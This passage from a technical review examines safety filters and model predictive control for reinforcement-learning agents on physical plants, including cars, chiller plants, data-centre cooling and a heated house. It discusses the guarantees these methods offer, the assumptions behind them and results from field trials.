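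A filter that chooses the nearest safe input would move the car from 0.9 to 1 and hold it there. A barrier function with $\gamma=0.5$ would let it approach the edge gradually, through 0.95 and 0.975. Both avoid chattering in this example, but neither prevents an agent from proposing inputs that are safe but erratic. Engineers can limit how fast the input may change, but the backup plan must then obey the same limit.

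### Safe but stuck

A safety filter can prevent a collision and still leave the agent stuck short of its goal. *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies* (Jun and Joa, 2026) gives an example in which a simulated car had to reach any one of four parking spaces. The car's learned policy proposed a route to each space and weighted each route by how promising it was. An ordinary predictive filter followed the route with the highest weight. When a wall blocked that route, the filter stopped the car in front of the wall and kept it there, because stopping was the smallest safe change to the proposed route.

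Jun and Joa compared this filter with two alternatives. One filtered the four routes separately and chose the result with the best short-term reward. The other, their own, searched for a safe trajectory that was likely under the policy's whole mixture of routes, so it could redirect the vehicle towards another parking space without an explicit switching rule. The table gives the number of successful runs out of 50.

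| Layout | Horizon | Highest-weight route | Four routes filtered separately | Whole mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred side blocked | 1 s | 0 | 0 | 48 |
| Preferred side blocked | 2 s | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Open | 1 s | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Open | 2 s | 50 | 17 | 49 |

None of the filtered cars collided, so the three filters look equally good if only collisions are counted. But they differed in speed. In the blocked layout with the longer horizon, filtering four routes separately took 237 milliseconds per step, while the mixture filter took 80. The controller acts every 100 milliseconds, so filtering the routes separately was too slow.

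The absence of collisions is an empirical result, and Jun and Joa acknowledge that their filter doesn't guarantee recursive feasibility. However, the car in their simulation can stop from any speed within one step, so the last part of an old plan can always become a stop. With stationary obstacles, a safe plan therefore always exists. A real car can't brake that quickly, so its filter would need a terminal set to guarantee this.

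They also derive a limit on how much reward the filter can cost. If $\epsilon$ is the largest advantage of any action over the policy's average behaviour and $\bar\delta$ limits the divergence between the filtered and original policies, the loss is at most

$$\frac{\sqrt2\,\gamma\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\bar\delta},$$

where $\gamma$ is now the discount factor. With $\gamma=0.99$, the factor in front of $\epsilon\sqrt{\bar\delta}$ is about 14,000, so the limit is very loose. It also requires a finite divergence, whereas a filter that outputs a single input has an infinite divergence from a policy that spreads its choices over a continuous range.

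### Filters built on learned models

A predictive filter needs a model, which engineers may not have for a complicated robot. Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics*, learn one with an ensemble, several neural networks that predict the same next state. Where the networks disagree, they probably lack data. For a single state variable, the filter measures confidence as

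$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2+\sigma_{\text{model}}^2},$$

where $\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2$ is the estimated randomness of the plant and $\sigma_{\text{model}}^2$ is the disagreement between the networks. Every plan has to stay where this ratio exceeds a threshold. This prevents the solver from exploiting a region in which the model is wrong but makes a plan look safe.

Frauenknecht and colleagues prove that their predicted sets contain every state the plant can reach, provided that the ensemble's average prediction is correct wherever its confidence is high and that engineers know how sharply the dynamics can change. The first assumption is demanding because networks trained on the same data can all make the same wrong prediction. In a test on a cartpole, a cart balancing a pole, all 100,000 simulated trajectories stayed inside the predicted sets.

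The training experiments used a version of the filter that replaced the rigorous sets with a simpler approximation, left out the feedback correction and softened the constraints. The paper states that these changes break the formal guarantee, so the evidence for this version is empirical. On a pendulum, a cartpole and a drone with twelve state variables, it had fewer failures than an earlier filter that used neural networks, and it earned similar rewards to unfiltered learning. Its optimisation converges slowly, which is another obstacle to using it on a machine.

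Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, learn an approximation of the Hamilton-Jacobi safe set from camera images. Their filter hands control to a learned backup policy when the predicted safety of the agent's action falls below a threshold. Because the predictions may be wrong, the filter raises or lowers the threshold according to its recent errors. It does this through a running error allowance $\alpha_t$:

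$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\lambda(\alpha-\text{err}_t).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the target error rate, $\lambda$ sets the speed of adjustment, and $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the plant turned out less safe than the filter's lower estimate and 0 otherwise. Each error reduces the allowance and makes the filter more cautious. With $\alpha=\alpha_1=0.2$ and $\lambda=0.05$, the error rate after 1,000 steps is within 1.7 percentage points of 20%. This guarantee covers only the long-run average, so errors can still happen at the worst moments, and it doesn't establish that the backup policy is safe.

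In a simulated driving task with obstacles, the filter reduced the number of unsafe steps but also made the car reach fewer goals. These results are averages over 25 runs of 1,000 steps.

| Controller | Unsafe steps | Steps under backup control | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent without a filter | 287 | – | 5.9 |
| Fixed threshold | 140 | 435 | 1.2 |
| Adaptive threshold, $\alpha=0.1$ | 20 | 463 | 0.8 |

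The adaptive threshold was much better than the fixed one on safety and only slightly worse on progress. But the table uses the learned value function to classify steps as unsafe, so it doesn't show how many collisions occurred. In a simpler task, with a car that had constant speed and three steering choices, all the controllers reached every goal. The adaptive filter reduced unsafe steps in this task from 15 per run to none under the training conditions, and from 17.8 to 2.4 when random disturbances affected speed and steering.

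### When the filter's own settings are learned

A fixed filter protects the plant from the agent's choices. If learning also chooses the filter's settings, the filter's safety guarantee may not hold under those settings.

Yin, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning*, keep the form of a predictive filter but learn its constraints from rewards instead of deriving them from a model. They tested the filter on a cartpole with a controller whose proposed actions contained increasing amounts of noise. The table gives the percentage of steps that broke a constraint.

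| Task and noise level | No filter | Filter with a linear model | Neural-network filter | Filter with learned constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stabilising, 5 | 78.67 | 0 | 7.37 | 0 |
| Stabilising, 8 | 85.31 | No solution | 9.56 | 0 |
| Tracking, 5 | 23.31 | 68.08 | 0 | 0 |
| Tracking, 8 | 97.33 | No solution | 0.67 | 0 |

In the tracking task with a noise level of 5, the model-based filter did worse than no filter. It used a linear approximation of a nonlinear plant, so its guarantee did not apply. But the same kind of filter also failed on a simpler plant that its linear model described exactly. A filter with an invariant terminal set and a feasible start should not fail there, because the noise affected only the proposed actions. The filter may have lacked a valid terminal set or had numerical problems, and the comparison probably makes predictive filters look worse than they are.

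Yin and colleagues also offer a way to certify the learned filter. An optimiser searches every state in a chosen safe set, and every action the agent could propose, for the combination that takes the next state furthest outside the set. If the next state stays inside even in this worst case, the filter is safe for any agent. The guarantee holds only for linear dynamics that engineers know exactly, although training needs no model. The search also skips states in which the learned constraints have no solution, so engineers would have to rule those out separately. Yin and colleagues report no completed certificate for the filters they tested, so the zeros in the table are empirical. Further training would require a new certificate, because each one covers only a fixed set of constraints.

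*Probabilistically safe and efficient model-based reinforcement learning* (Airaldi, De Schutter and Dabiri, 2025), from Delft, learns a smaller part of the safety condition, the barrier parameter $\gamma$, and builds the condition into an MPC rather than a separate filter. The algorithm may choose any $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. If $h(x_k)\ge 0$, then $(1-\gamma)h(x_k)$ is never negative, so every input that meets the condition keeps the next state safe. Even an untrained agent that changes $\gamma$ at each step therefore inherits safety, provided that an input meeting the condition exists. With $\gamma=0$, for example, a car must not get any closer to the edge than it is now, which may be impossible if it is already drifting outwards. Airaldi and colleagues assume that the problem always has a solution and use slack in practice.

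Their guarantee is probabilistic because the disturbances have no upper bound. The MPC draws $M$ random disturbances and requires the barrier condition to hold for all of them. For convex problems with a one-step horizon and two inputs, a violation probability of at most $\xi$ per step, with confidence $1-\beta$, requires

$$M\ge\frac{2}{\xi}\Big(\ln\frac1\beta+2\Big).$$

To limit the risk to 5% over twelve steps, an engineer could allow 0.42% per step. At 99% confidence, that takes about 3,200 samples. Airaldi and colleagues used 32, for which the formula supports a limit of only about 41% per step. They call the formula conservative, and the violation rate they measured on their two-state plant was only about 0.09% during training and 0.1% afterwards. A fixed MPC with a twelve-step horizon had a rate of 0.08% but needed almost a hundred times as much computing time. The experiment is good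 evidence that the violation rate is low on this plant, but the theorem does not guarantee such a low rate with 32 samples.

Dzhumageldyev, Airaldi and Dabiri (2025), in *Safe model-based Reinforcement Learning via Model Predictive Control and Control Barrier Functions*, let a neural network choose $\gamma$ for each obstacle and each step of the plan. They warn that its choices may swing widely between steps, so they also test a network with memory to make them more consistent. In a task with one fixed and two moving obstacles, the untrained controller drove into a moving obstacle. After training, it slowed down earlier and avoided the collision. The network with memory reached a 7.7% lower cost and needed about 170 fewer training episodes.

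That collision is a counterexample to inheritance, because the same controller was safe or unsafe depending on its training. The constraints were soft, but the slack penalty was over a billion, so a weak penalty probably didn't cause the collision. More likely, the controller had approached the obstacle too fast and no safe plan remained, or the solver missed one. Dzhumageldyev and colleagues leave recursive feasibility outside the scope of their paper. For stationary obstacles, engineers could put a predictive filter with fixed settings after such a controller. The network could then learn when to slow down, and a bad choice of $\gamma$ would waste time rather than cause a crash, if the filter's assumptions hold.

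## What happens when the model is wrong or the solver fails?

A robust MPC, or a safety filter built like one, protects the plant only if its model allows for everything the plant can do. Write $S_+(x,u)$ for the set of states that the real plant can reach in one step from the state $x$ under the input $u$, and $\hat S_+(x,u)$ for the set that the model predicts. The condition is

$$S_+(x,u)\subseteq\hat S_+(x,u)\quad\text{for every } x \text{ and } u .$$

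Because the condition covers every state and input, it applies wherever the agent takes the plant, so inheritance can rely on it. For the same reason, a single measurement can refute the condition but no finite number can prove it, which Zanon and Gros call a fundamental limitation. Without further assumptions about the plant, the only set certain to contain every future state is the set of all conceivable states, which is useless for planning.

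Collecting more data makes a measured disturbance bound more reliable, but only slowly. Suppose the disturbances are independent draws from one continuous distribution, and an engineer takes the range of the first $n$ as the bound. The next disturbance falls outside that range with probability $2/(n+1)$, or about 0.2% after 1,000 measurements. Over the next 1,000 steps, the chance that at least one disturbance falls outside it is about 75%, because they all stay inside only if both the largest and the smallest of the 2,000 values are in the first half. The chance is also about 75% for a million steps after a million measurements.

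How much this matters depends on how far later disturbances exceed the measured ones. If the disturbance is uniformly distributed between $-0.1$ and $0.1$, the excess is tiny, and raising the largest of 1,000 measured values by 1% covers the true upper limit with over 99% probability. *Virtual Reference Feedback Tuning for linear discrete-time systems with robust stability guarantees* (2022) inflates an estimated error bound in this way. But a gust that comes once in 100,000 steps is probably missing from the first 1,000 measurements, and it may be twice as strong as anything in them.

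### Widening the set after a surprise

Set-membership identification keeps only the models that are consistent with every observation so far. Zanon and Gros fix a linear model and, after each step, compute the disturbance that would explain the difference between prediction and measurement:

$$w_k=x_{k+1}-(Ax_k+Bu_k+b).$$

A list of inequalities, $M_i w\le m_i$, describes the disturbance set. If a new disturbance breaks one of them, the software moves that boundary outwards:

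$$m_i\leftarrow\max(m_i,\;M_i w_k).$$

Only the outermost disturbances in the history need to be stored, because a disturbance that lies between earlier ones adds no information. The number of outermost points can still keep growing.

For the plant $x^+=x+u+w$ with the limit $x\le1$ and an assumed bound of $|w|\le0.1$, the MPC tightens the limit on the planned state to 0.9 and plans to reach it. If the disturbance turns out to be 0.15, the state lands at 1.05 and violates the original limit. The software then raises the disturbance bound to 0.15 and lowers the limit on the planned state to 0.85, which protects the plant against the next disturbance of this size but can't prevent the violation that has already occurred.

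Zanon and Gros write that safety typically returns quickly after such a miss, because the parameters adjust at once. Safety returns quickly here if the input can reach 0.3, since a shift of $-0.2$ is enough to meet the new limit. But in the doubling plant $x^+=2x+u$, no permitted input can bring the state back once it is past its limit.

Some methods, such as the one in *Robust Adaptive Model Predictive Control* (2019), instead take the disturbance bound as given and use each measurement to narrow the range of possible model coefficients. Suppose the plant is $x^+=x+bu+w$ with an unknown $b$, and an input of 0.3 moves the state by 0.45. If $|w|\le0.1$, $b$ must lie between 1.17 and 1.83. But if $b$ is really 1 and the disturbance was 0.15, which exceeds the assumed bound, the narrowed range excludes the true value.

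Robust designs also tend to start with a disturbance bound that is too wide. *Learning-based Rigid Tube Model Predictive Control* (2023) starts with such a bound and learns a smaller one from data to make the controller less conservative. Each reduction brings back the risk of excluding a rare disturbance.

An agent may also help choose the set. Ordinary set-membership methods look for the smallest set that contains the data, while Zanon and Gros let reinforcement learning pick the shape that gives the best performance, as long as it contains every observed disturbance. This avoids unnecessary caution, but the learned set will probably fit the data most tightly in the directions where a margin would reduce reward. The plant runs close to a limit in those directions, so the margin is likely to be smallest where an unexpected disturbance would do the most harm.

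### How an agent finds the gaps

Suppose the model leaves out a nonlinear effect, and the real disturbance can reach $0.15x^2$. Engineers test the plant between $-0.8$ and $0.8$, measure disturbances of at most 0.096, and adopt a bound of 0.1. An agent then learns that the reward rises with $x$ and holds the plant at 0.9, outside the tested range. The plant itself has not changed, but the disturbance there can reach 0.12, which is enough to take the state to 1.02.

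This will happen often, because the best operating point of a constrained plant tends to lie at a limit. Factories earn more at full throughput, and a racing line uses all the grip the tyres have. A cautious hand-tuned controller keeps the plant in the middle of its range, so years of operating logs may contain very little data from near the limits.

A safety filter does not remove an agent's incentive to approach the constraints. In *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues warn that an agent detached from its filter may constantly try to do so.

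### Bounds from learned models

Koller and colleagues replace the fixed bound with one that depends on the state. They split the plant into a known model $h$ and an unknown error $g$, and fit a Gaussian process to $g$. For each combination $z$ of state and input, this gives an estimate $\mu(z)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(z)$, which is large where data are scarce. Their safety proof needs

$$|g(z)-\mu(z)|\le\beta\,\sigma(z),\qquad \beta=B+4\lambda\sqrt{\gamma+1+\ln(1/\delta)} .$$

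Here $\lambda$ is the noise level, $\gamma$ measures how much the data can reveal about $g$, and $\delta$ is the permitted probability of failure. $B$ limits the complexity of $g$, measured by its norm in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), a family of functions that the Gaussian process can represent. The planner encloses the future state in a sequence of ellipsoids. These must all lie inside the constraints, and the last must lie in a safe set.

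Koller and colleagues show that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the plant respects its constraints at every step, however long it runs. They assume that the plant is deterministic, that the controller knows the true state, that $B$ is valid, and that a backup controller can keep the plant within its limits once it is in the safe set.

In their experiments they set $\beta=2$, because the theoretical value can be conservative. With $B=1$, $\lambda=0.1$, $\gamma=20$ and $\delta=0.01$, the formula gives 3.0, and with $B=5$ it gives 7.0. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) names this work among many that use such shortcuts and concludes that the implementations lose their theoretical guarantees. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) reports that an invalid bound on the norm led to significant safety violations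 in numerical experiments.

The fundamental limitation also applies to estimating $B$ from data, because a function can look smooth at every measured point and still have a narrow spike between two of them. The review *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control* (2025) calls the problem largely unsolved. In *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025), Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues estimate the norm with statistical guarantees. They have used this method to tune policies in simulators and on a real inverted pendulum.

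Fiedler and colleagues assume only a limit $L$ on how fast the safety measure can change with the settings, so they don't need the norm. If the safety measure at one setting is 0.5 above the threshold and $L=2$, every setting within 0.25 of it is also safe, ignoring measurement noise. Engineers may find $L$ easier to judge from physics, but they still have to assume it.

The ensemble filter of Frauenknecht and colleagues relies on the assumptions that average predictions are correct and that the region of reliable predictions only grows as training continues. It needs the second assumption because it enlarges its terminal set with plans from earlier episodes. Neural networks can get worse in one region while they learn about another, so a plan that was sound before retraining may not be sound afterwards. Frauenknecht and colleagues also took the noise bound and the smoothness constants as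 known in the test where all 100,000 trajectories stayed inside the predicted sets.

Conformal prediction needs no such constants. An engineer records the largest prediction error in each of 99 runs and sorts these errors from smallest to largest. The next run's largest error has at least a 95% chance of being no greater than the 95th value, whatever the model or the noise. The runs only have to be exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. Successive steps of one trajectory are not exchangeable, as Huriot and colleagues point out, though repeated runs of the same task can be.

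A new policy breaks this condition because it visits different states and makes different errors. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) therefore treats a threshold as valid only for the policy that produced the data, and adds a margin for the shift in the data when the policy changes. Other people's reactions can also cause a shift. In *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025), pedestrians react to how a vehicle drives, so data about them become outdated when the vehicle's policy changes.

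Conformal prediction thus certifies one particular agent, whereas inheritance has to hold for any agent.

| Source of the bound | What the guarantee is conditional on | Does it cover a different agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed disturbance set | The set contains every disturbance in every state the plant may visit | Yes |
| Set fitted to observations | No later disturbance falls outside it | Yes, but a new agent can make such a disturbance likelier |
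| Gaussian process | A valid complexity bound, noise level and covariance function | Yes |
| Ensemble | Correct average predictions wherever the networks agree, and valid smoothness constants | Yes, if plans stay where the networks agree |
| Conformal prediction | Exchangeable runs | Only with an added margin |

### Errors in the measured state

Even a perfect model gives wrong predictions if it starts from the wrong state. Suppose a car is travelling at 10 m/s, 9.5 metres from a wall, and can brake at 5 m/s², but its speed sensor reads 9.5 m/s. The computed stopping distance is 9.0 metres, so the car appears to have enough room. It needs 10 metres, so it hits the wall at 2.2 m/s.

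The usual remedy is to add another margin. If the sensor in the earlier example can be wrong by 0.05, the MPC has to lower its limit on the planned state from 0.9 to 0.85. Koller and colleagues suggest doing the equivalent in their method by starting the prediction from a set that contains the true state instead of from a single point.

Engineers can compute such a set by keeping every state that fits both the past measurements and the assumed disturbance bound. *Robust output feedback model predictive control using online estimation bounds* (2021) explains that the exact set grows more complex without limit as measurements accumulate, and that simply discarding old measurements may make the MPC lose recursive feasibility. If the disturbance bound is wrong, it can make the estimate of the current state inaccurate as well as the prediction of the next one.

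A sensor error matters less in the agent than in the MPC. If inheritance holds, an agent that receives the wrong speed chooses unsuitable weights, and the car drives badly but stays within its constraints. The same error in the MPC can make the car violate a constraint.

### When the solver runs out of time

When a solver returns no plan, the problem may have no solution, or the solver may have failed to find one that exists. *Inherently robust suboptimal MPC for autonomous racing with anytime feasible SQP* (2024) notes that a nonlinear solver can fail to converge on a feasible problem, or may converge too slowly. An "anytime feasible" solver reduces the risk by making each intermediate plan satisfy the constraints, so the software can stop early and use the latest plan.

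For simpler problems, engineers can sometimes prove in advance that the solver will finish within a time limit. This proof, called an execution-time certificate, has to cover the worst case, because a solver whose average time is below the sampling interval can still give some late answers. According to *A direct optimization algorithm for input-constrained MPC* (2023), certificates are hard to obtain when the problem data change over time, as they do when an agent adjusts parameters. The paper's algorithm needs a number of iterations that depends only on the problem's dimensions, but it handles limits only on the inputs, not on the states.

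Changing the weights can slow a solver down even though it leaves the feasible plans alone. The condition number $\kappa$ is the ratio between the steepest and the shallowest curvature of the cost. For the cost $q_1u_1^2+q_2u_2^2$, it is just the larger weight divided by the smaller. Solvers that follow the slope of the cost struggle when this ratio is large, because a step short enough for the steep direction makes little progress in the shallow one. McInerney, Kerrigan and Constantinides (2019), in *Bounding Computational Complexity under Cost Function Scaling in Predictive Control*, use a limit on the iterations of one such method, which in most cases is

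$$\frac{\ln(\epsilon/\Delta)}{\ln\!\big(1-\sqrt{1/\kappa}\big)} ,$$

rounded up, where $\Delta$ describes the initial error and $\epsilon$ the permitted one. To reduce the error by a factor of a million, the limit is 37 iterations for $\kappa=10$, 132 for $\kappa=100$ and 1,375 for $\kappa=10{,}000$.

In one example, McInerney and colleagues found that the number of solver iterations tripled between the two extremes of the weighting, while the size of the state fell by only 5%. An agent rewarded for tracking might accept that trade-off without considering the added computation. The terminal weight and the horizon also matter, and *Suboptimal Shrinking Horizon MPC with a Lower Hessian Condition Number* (2025) adjusts both to lower the condition number.

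The effect depends on the type of solver. In *Real-Time Model Predictive Control Algorithms for Autonomous Spacecraft Guidance* (2026), a 100-step horizon raised the condition number to about $3.2\times10^{11}$. This worsened the performance of a gradient-based solver but did not affect solvers that factorise the matrices exactly. Engineers who let an agent change the weights should therefore time the solver at the worst combination of weights the agent can choose, not at a typical one.

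### What a fallback needs

When the solver fails, Koller and colleagues follow the rest of the previous plan, as some safety filters do, and then switch to their backup controller. They could not prove that their MPC problem always has a solution, but their safety proof holds without that guarantee because of this fallback.

The old plan eventually runs out, so *Receding-Constraint Model Predictive Control using a Learned Approximate Control-Invariant Set* (2023) prepares a safe stop before it does. After the first failure, the robot follows its last feasible plan while a second processor computes a trajectory that brings it safely to rest from a state near the plan's end. If the plan has 20 steps of 50 milliseconds, the processor has just under a second. This works only if a safe stop exists from that state, which a learned terminal set that is only approximately invariant cannot guarantee.

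*Robust Model Predictive Control for nonlinear discrete-time systems* (2024) describes a controller that stores a valid trajectory together with feedback rules that correct deviations from it. The constraints hold even if the solver never succeeds again, as long as a valid trajectory was available at the start and the disturbances stay within their bound. Performance suffers, though, because the plant keeps following an old plan.

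Old plans are less reliable in traffic, because a pedestrian may have stepped onto the road since the last successful solve. *Safety-Oriented Dynamic Path Planning for Automated Vehicles* (2025) reuses part of the previous plan only after checking that it is safe and still close enough to the vehicle's present state. Another option is for a second controller to compute a stopping trajectory in parallel. With soft constraints, the software should also check the slack before it stores a plan, because a plan that already breaks a limit can't serve as a fallback.

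None of this helps if the model is wrong. Suppose a car is 12 metres from a wall at 10 m/s, and its MPC assumes braking at 5 m/s², but on the wet road the brakes deliver only 4. The car needs 12.5 metres to stop, so it will hit the wall even if it brakes fully from the start. The MPC, replanning every half-second, still finds a feasible plan at the start and after 0.5 and 1 second. It first fails to find one after 1.5 seconds, when the car is 1.5 metres from the wall and moving at 4 m/s. The stored plan can't prevent the crash because it relies on the same brakes. Comparing predictions with measurements would have exposed the fault after the first half-second, when the car was travelling at 8 m/s instead of the predicted 7.5. That was too late for this car, but one further from the wall could still have stopped.

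## What has been shown on real machines and plants?

*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a learned system that controls the cooling of several Google data centres. An earlier version, from 2016, only recommended settings, which operators checked and entered by hand. Every five minutes, the newer version reads thousands of sensors, uses neural networks to predict the energy use and temperatures that would follow from different actions, and sends the best permitted action directly to the data centre. Google's engineers kept an older controller ready to take over in case its predictions were wrong.

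The software first discards actions whose outcome it cannot predict confidently and checks the rest against limits that the operators set. The local control system then checks the chosen action against its own limits. If the system breaks a limit anyway, the ordinary hand-written rules take over automatically, and operators can switch to them at any time. None of these safeguards proves that the system is safe. The engineers also restricted the system to a narrow operating range, accepting smaller savings as a result.

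When the system was launched, cooling used 12% less energy than in the past, and after nine months it used about 30% less. Because the baseline is the sites' own history, changes in weather, computing load or equipment may explain part of the difference. Gamble and Gao say that the system operates "safely and dependably", but they do not say how often it broke a limit, the rules took over or operators stepped in, so outsiders cannot tell how often it needed its safeguards.

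*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count this system as confirmed reinforcement learning, because it could instead be model predictive control (MPC). The difference between the two is small here. A closely related Google algorithm scores up to 100,000 candidate actions by their predicted energy use over the next 15 minutes, as an MPC with a learned model and a short horizon might. Unlike an ordinary MPC, it also tries a promising but uncertain action 5% of the time and retrains every day.

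### Two chiller plants with 83 limits

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes tests of that algorithm on two plants that chill water for air conditioning. One served a university campus, and the other a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. The agent chose twelve settings, such as water temperatures and the number of pumps. For three months at each site, it alternated daily with rules written by Trane, which supplied the control systems.

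The agent had to respect 59 limits on its own settings and 24 on later sensor readings. It could satisfy the first group with certainty by never proposing a forbidden setting. For the second, ten neural networks predicted each reading, and the agent kept an action $a$ only if

$$\mu_a+\sigma_a\le u ,$$

where $\mu_a$ is the average prediction, $\sigma_a$ the disagreement between the networks and $u$ the limit. If the prediction error were normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma_a$, an action that only just passed would still break the limit 16% of the time. Luo and colleagues considered a hard guarantee on future readings impossible, and the plants could tolerate small violations.

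The 15-minute horizon was too short for deciding how many chillers to run. To avoid wear, a chiller may not switch on and off more than once every two hours, so before turning one off, the agent would have to predict that the others could meet the cooling demand for that long. The team used a hand-written rule to set the number of chillers. For the other settings, the algorithm had nothing like a terminal set to ensure that an acceptable action would exist at the next step.

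Sometimes no action met all the limits, because the limits contradicted one another. The agent then returned control of the plant to Trane's rules. It also did this if it exceeded a limit by more than a tolerated amount, and people at either company could switch it off. Luo and colleagues don't report how often these handovers happened.

Energy use fell by about 9% at one site and 13% at the other. This comparison is much stronger than the one for the data centres. The analysis matched hours with similar outdoor temperature and cooling load, and left out the first two hours after each change of controller. Trane had also tuned its rules beforehand, so the baseline was better than it would be in most buildings. But the savings were smaller in hot weather and at high load, and neither trial covered a full year.

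Luo and colleagues show results for one site, where the agent respected the 24 sensor limits most of the time, about as often as Trane's rules did. That may be good enough for a building owner who already accepts those rules, but it falls well short of a hard constraint. During the trials, the team also worked with Trane to relax some limits that were so tight that both controllers broke them.

One of the agent's successes shows how much a limit depends on its sensor. The water supply had an upper limit of 45°F, but the chiller's own sensor read 2°F higher than the supply sensor used for the limit. The agent learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which brought the supply reading to exactly 45°F. Luo and colleagues count this as a correction for poor calibration, which is right if the supply sensor was accurate. If the supply sensor read 2°F too low, the water was at 47°F, but the records would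 show no violation.

### An MPC that learned in an occupied house

An agent that retunes an MPC's weights has also heated a family-sized house in Indiana. Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, ran it for a month in winter. The MPC planned 24 hours ahead, in steps of one hour, and minimised a cost equivalent to

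$$\sum_i\Big[O\,(T_i-T_i^{\text{target}})^2+R_{\text{hp}}P_{\text{hp},i}^2+R_{\text{bh}}P_{\text{bh},i}^2\Big].$$

Here $T$ is the indoor temperature, $P_{\text{hp}}$ is the heat pump's power and $P_{\text{bh}}$ is the power of a less efficient backup heater. Every midnight, the agent adjusted the thermal model and the three weights $O$, $R_{\text{hp}}$ and $R_{\text{bh}}$. Only the power limits were hard constraints, so inheritance could not have protected the occupants from the cold even if every premise had held.

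Not all of the premises held. The thermostat accepted only temperature settings, so the software sent it the next planned temperature, rounded to half a degree. The manufacturer's controller then set the power, which sometimes differed considerably from what was planned. The MPC and the thermostat also measured temperature in different places.

The agent started by imitating the existing controller, which was supposed to make its first days safe. But the imitation left the temperature weight $O$ close to zero, and the house became so cold that an occupant reported discomfort on the second day. The agent quickly raised the weight. Two more reports followed in the middle of the month, although the house was then at 18°C, the temperature the occupants had requested for those hours.

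Mulayim and colleagues compared the agent with a constant thermostat setting and with an MPC that engineers had tuned by hand. The PPD in the table is a standard estimate of the percentage of people who would find the temperature uncomfortable. Practitioners usually accept values up to 10%.

| | Constant setting | Hand-tuned MPC | Learning agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy saving, adjusted for outdoor temperature | – | 18.1% | 20.9% |
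| Energy saving, also adjusted for indoor temperature | – | 11.3% | 8.0% |
| Average indoor temperature | 19.9°C | 19.1°C | 18.3°C |
| Average PPD | 7.3% | 9.9% | 13.5% |

More than half of the agent's estimated saving thus came from keeping the house cooler. The agent's savings were not statistically significantly different from the hand-tuned MPC's by either measure. The controllers also ran in different winters, the agent in 2025 and the others in 2022 and 2023. The agent had a clearer advantage in labour, as Mulayim and colleagues estimate that setting up the control software in another house would take about two days for the agent and five for the MPC.

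Most of the parameters were still changing when the month-long trial ended, so the trial does not support the assumption in Gros and Zanon's stability theorem that the parameters converge. The weight on heat-pump power fell to zero, and Mulayim and colleagues could not explain why. The learned model also implied that sunshine cools the house. In the model, the building's walls and contents stayed at about 26°C, which would supply about 7 kilowatts of free heat to a room at 19°C. This was offset by about twice as much heat loss to the outdoors as in the hand-tuned model.

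These errors could also affect the weights, because the agent calculated its reward from the MPC's predictions rather than from what happened in the house. In a house with a working thermostat, the errors caused a few uncomfortable hours. If an agent learned a model with similar errors for a plant with a dangerous limit, the MPC's constraint check could become worthless.

A month is a long trial in this field. Mulayim and colleagues know of only four earlier trials of reinforcement learning in residential buildings, totalling 43 days. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) describes a longer trial without an MPC. Silvestri and colleagues trained an agent on a simplified thermal model and then let it cool a real building for two months. The agent controlled the temperature 68% better than the best rule-based controller without using more energy. In simulation,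 however, it had needed 29% more energy than an ideal MPC to control the temperature equally well.

### Logs that hide what an action does

The house's model had trouble because the thermostat setting hardly changed in its training data. Luo and colleagues had a similar problem. Trane's rules always responded to the same situation in the same way, so the networks could predict energy use well from the situation alone, without using the agent's settings. An agent that chooses actions by their predicted effects cannot use such a model.

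The team therefore tested whether the networks had learned known relationships, for example that running too many chillers at low load wastes energy. They also chose the networks' inputs by hand. The networks still missed the effect of some pumps. In the end, the team trained them only on data from the agent's own operation, although there was about ten times as much data from rule-based operation.

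Ali, Rehman and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Valves*, found a more misleading version of this problem in hotels. They built a simulator from records of chilled-water valves and room temperatures. Opening a valve cools a room, but the existing controller opens valves when rooms are hot, so for some rooms the simulator learned to associate open valves with heat. They abandoned the simulator and now train the agent directly on recorded data, with a penalty for straying far from the policy already in use.

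Low prediction error on past data is therefore weak evidence that a model covers every input the agent may choose, which robust MPC requires. Exploration can supply the missing data, but on a working plant it requires limits that hold before the model is accurate. In the chiller plants, the 59 limits on the agent's own settings held from the start because they didn't depend on predictions.

### Race cars and a predictive filter

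A predictive safety filter is much closer to the theory in the earlier sections than the cooling systems are. Tearle, Wabersich and colleagues (2021), in *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control*, tested one on a 1:28-scale remote-controlled car on a track 80 centimetres wide. The filter looked 80 times a second for a plan that would keep the car on the track for 0.75 seconds and end in a terminal set around the centre line.

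A person with a joystick proposed the inputs in the first experiment, and a neural network trained to copy a racing MPC proposed them in the second. The network learned by imitation rather than reinforcement learning, since it had no reward to maximise. This difference does not affect the filter's guarantee, which is meant to cover any proposed input.

Tearle and colleagues define safety strictly, as satisfying every constraint at every future step. Their implementation was less strict in several ways:

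- The track limits and the terminal set were soft constraints.
- The terminal set was designed to be invariant on stretches of constant curvature, and the guarantee did not strictly cover the points where the curvature changed.
- To check the set, an optimiser searched for a state that would leave it, starting from 1,000 random points. It found none, which is good evidence but no proof, because such a search can miss a counterexample.
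- The model had no margin for disturbances.
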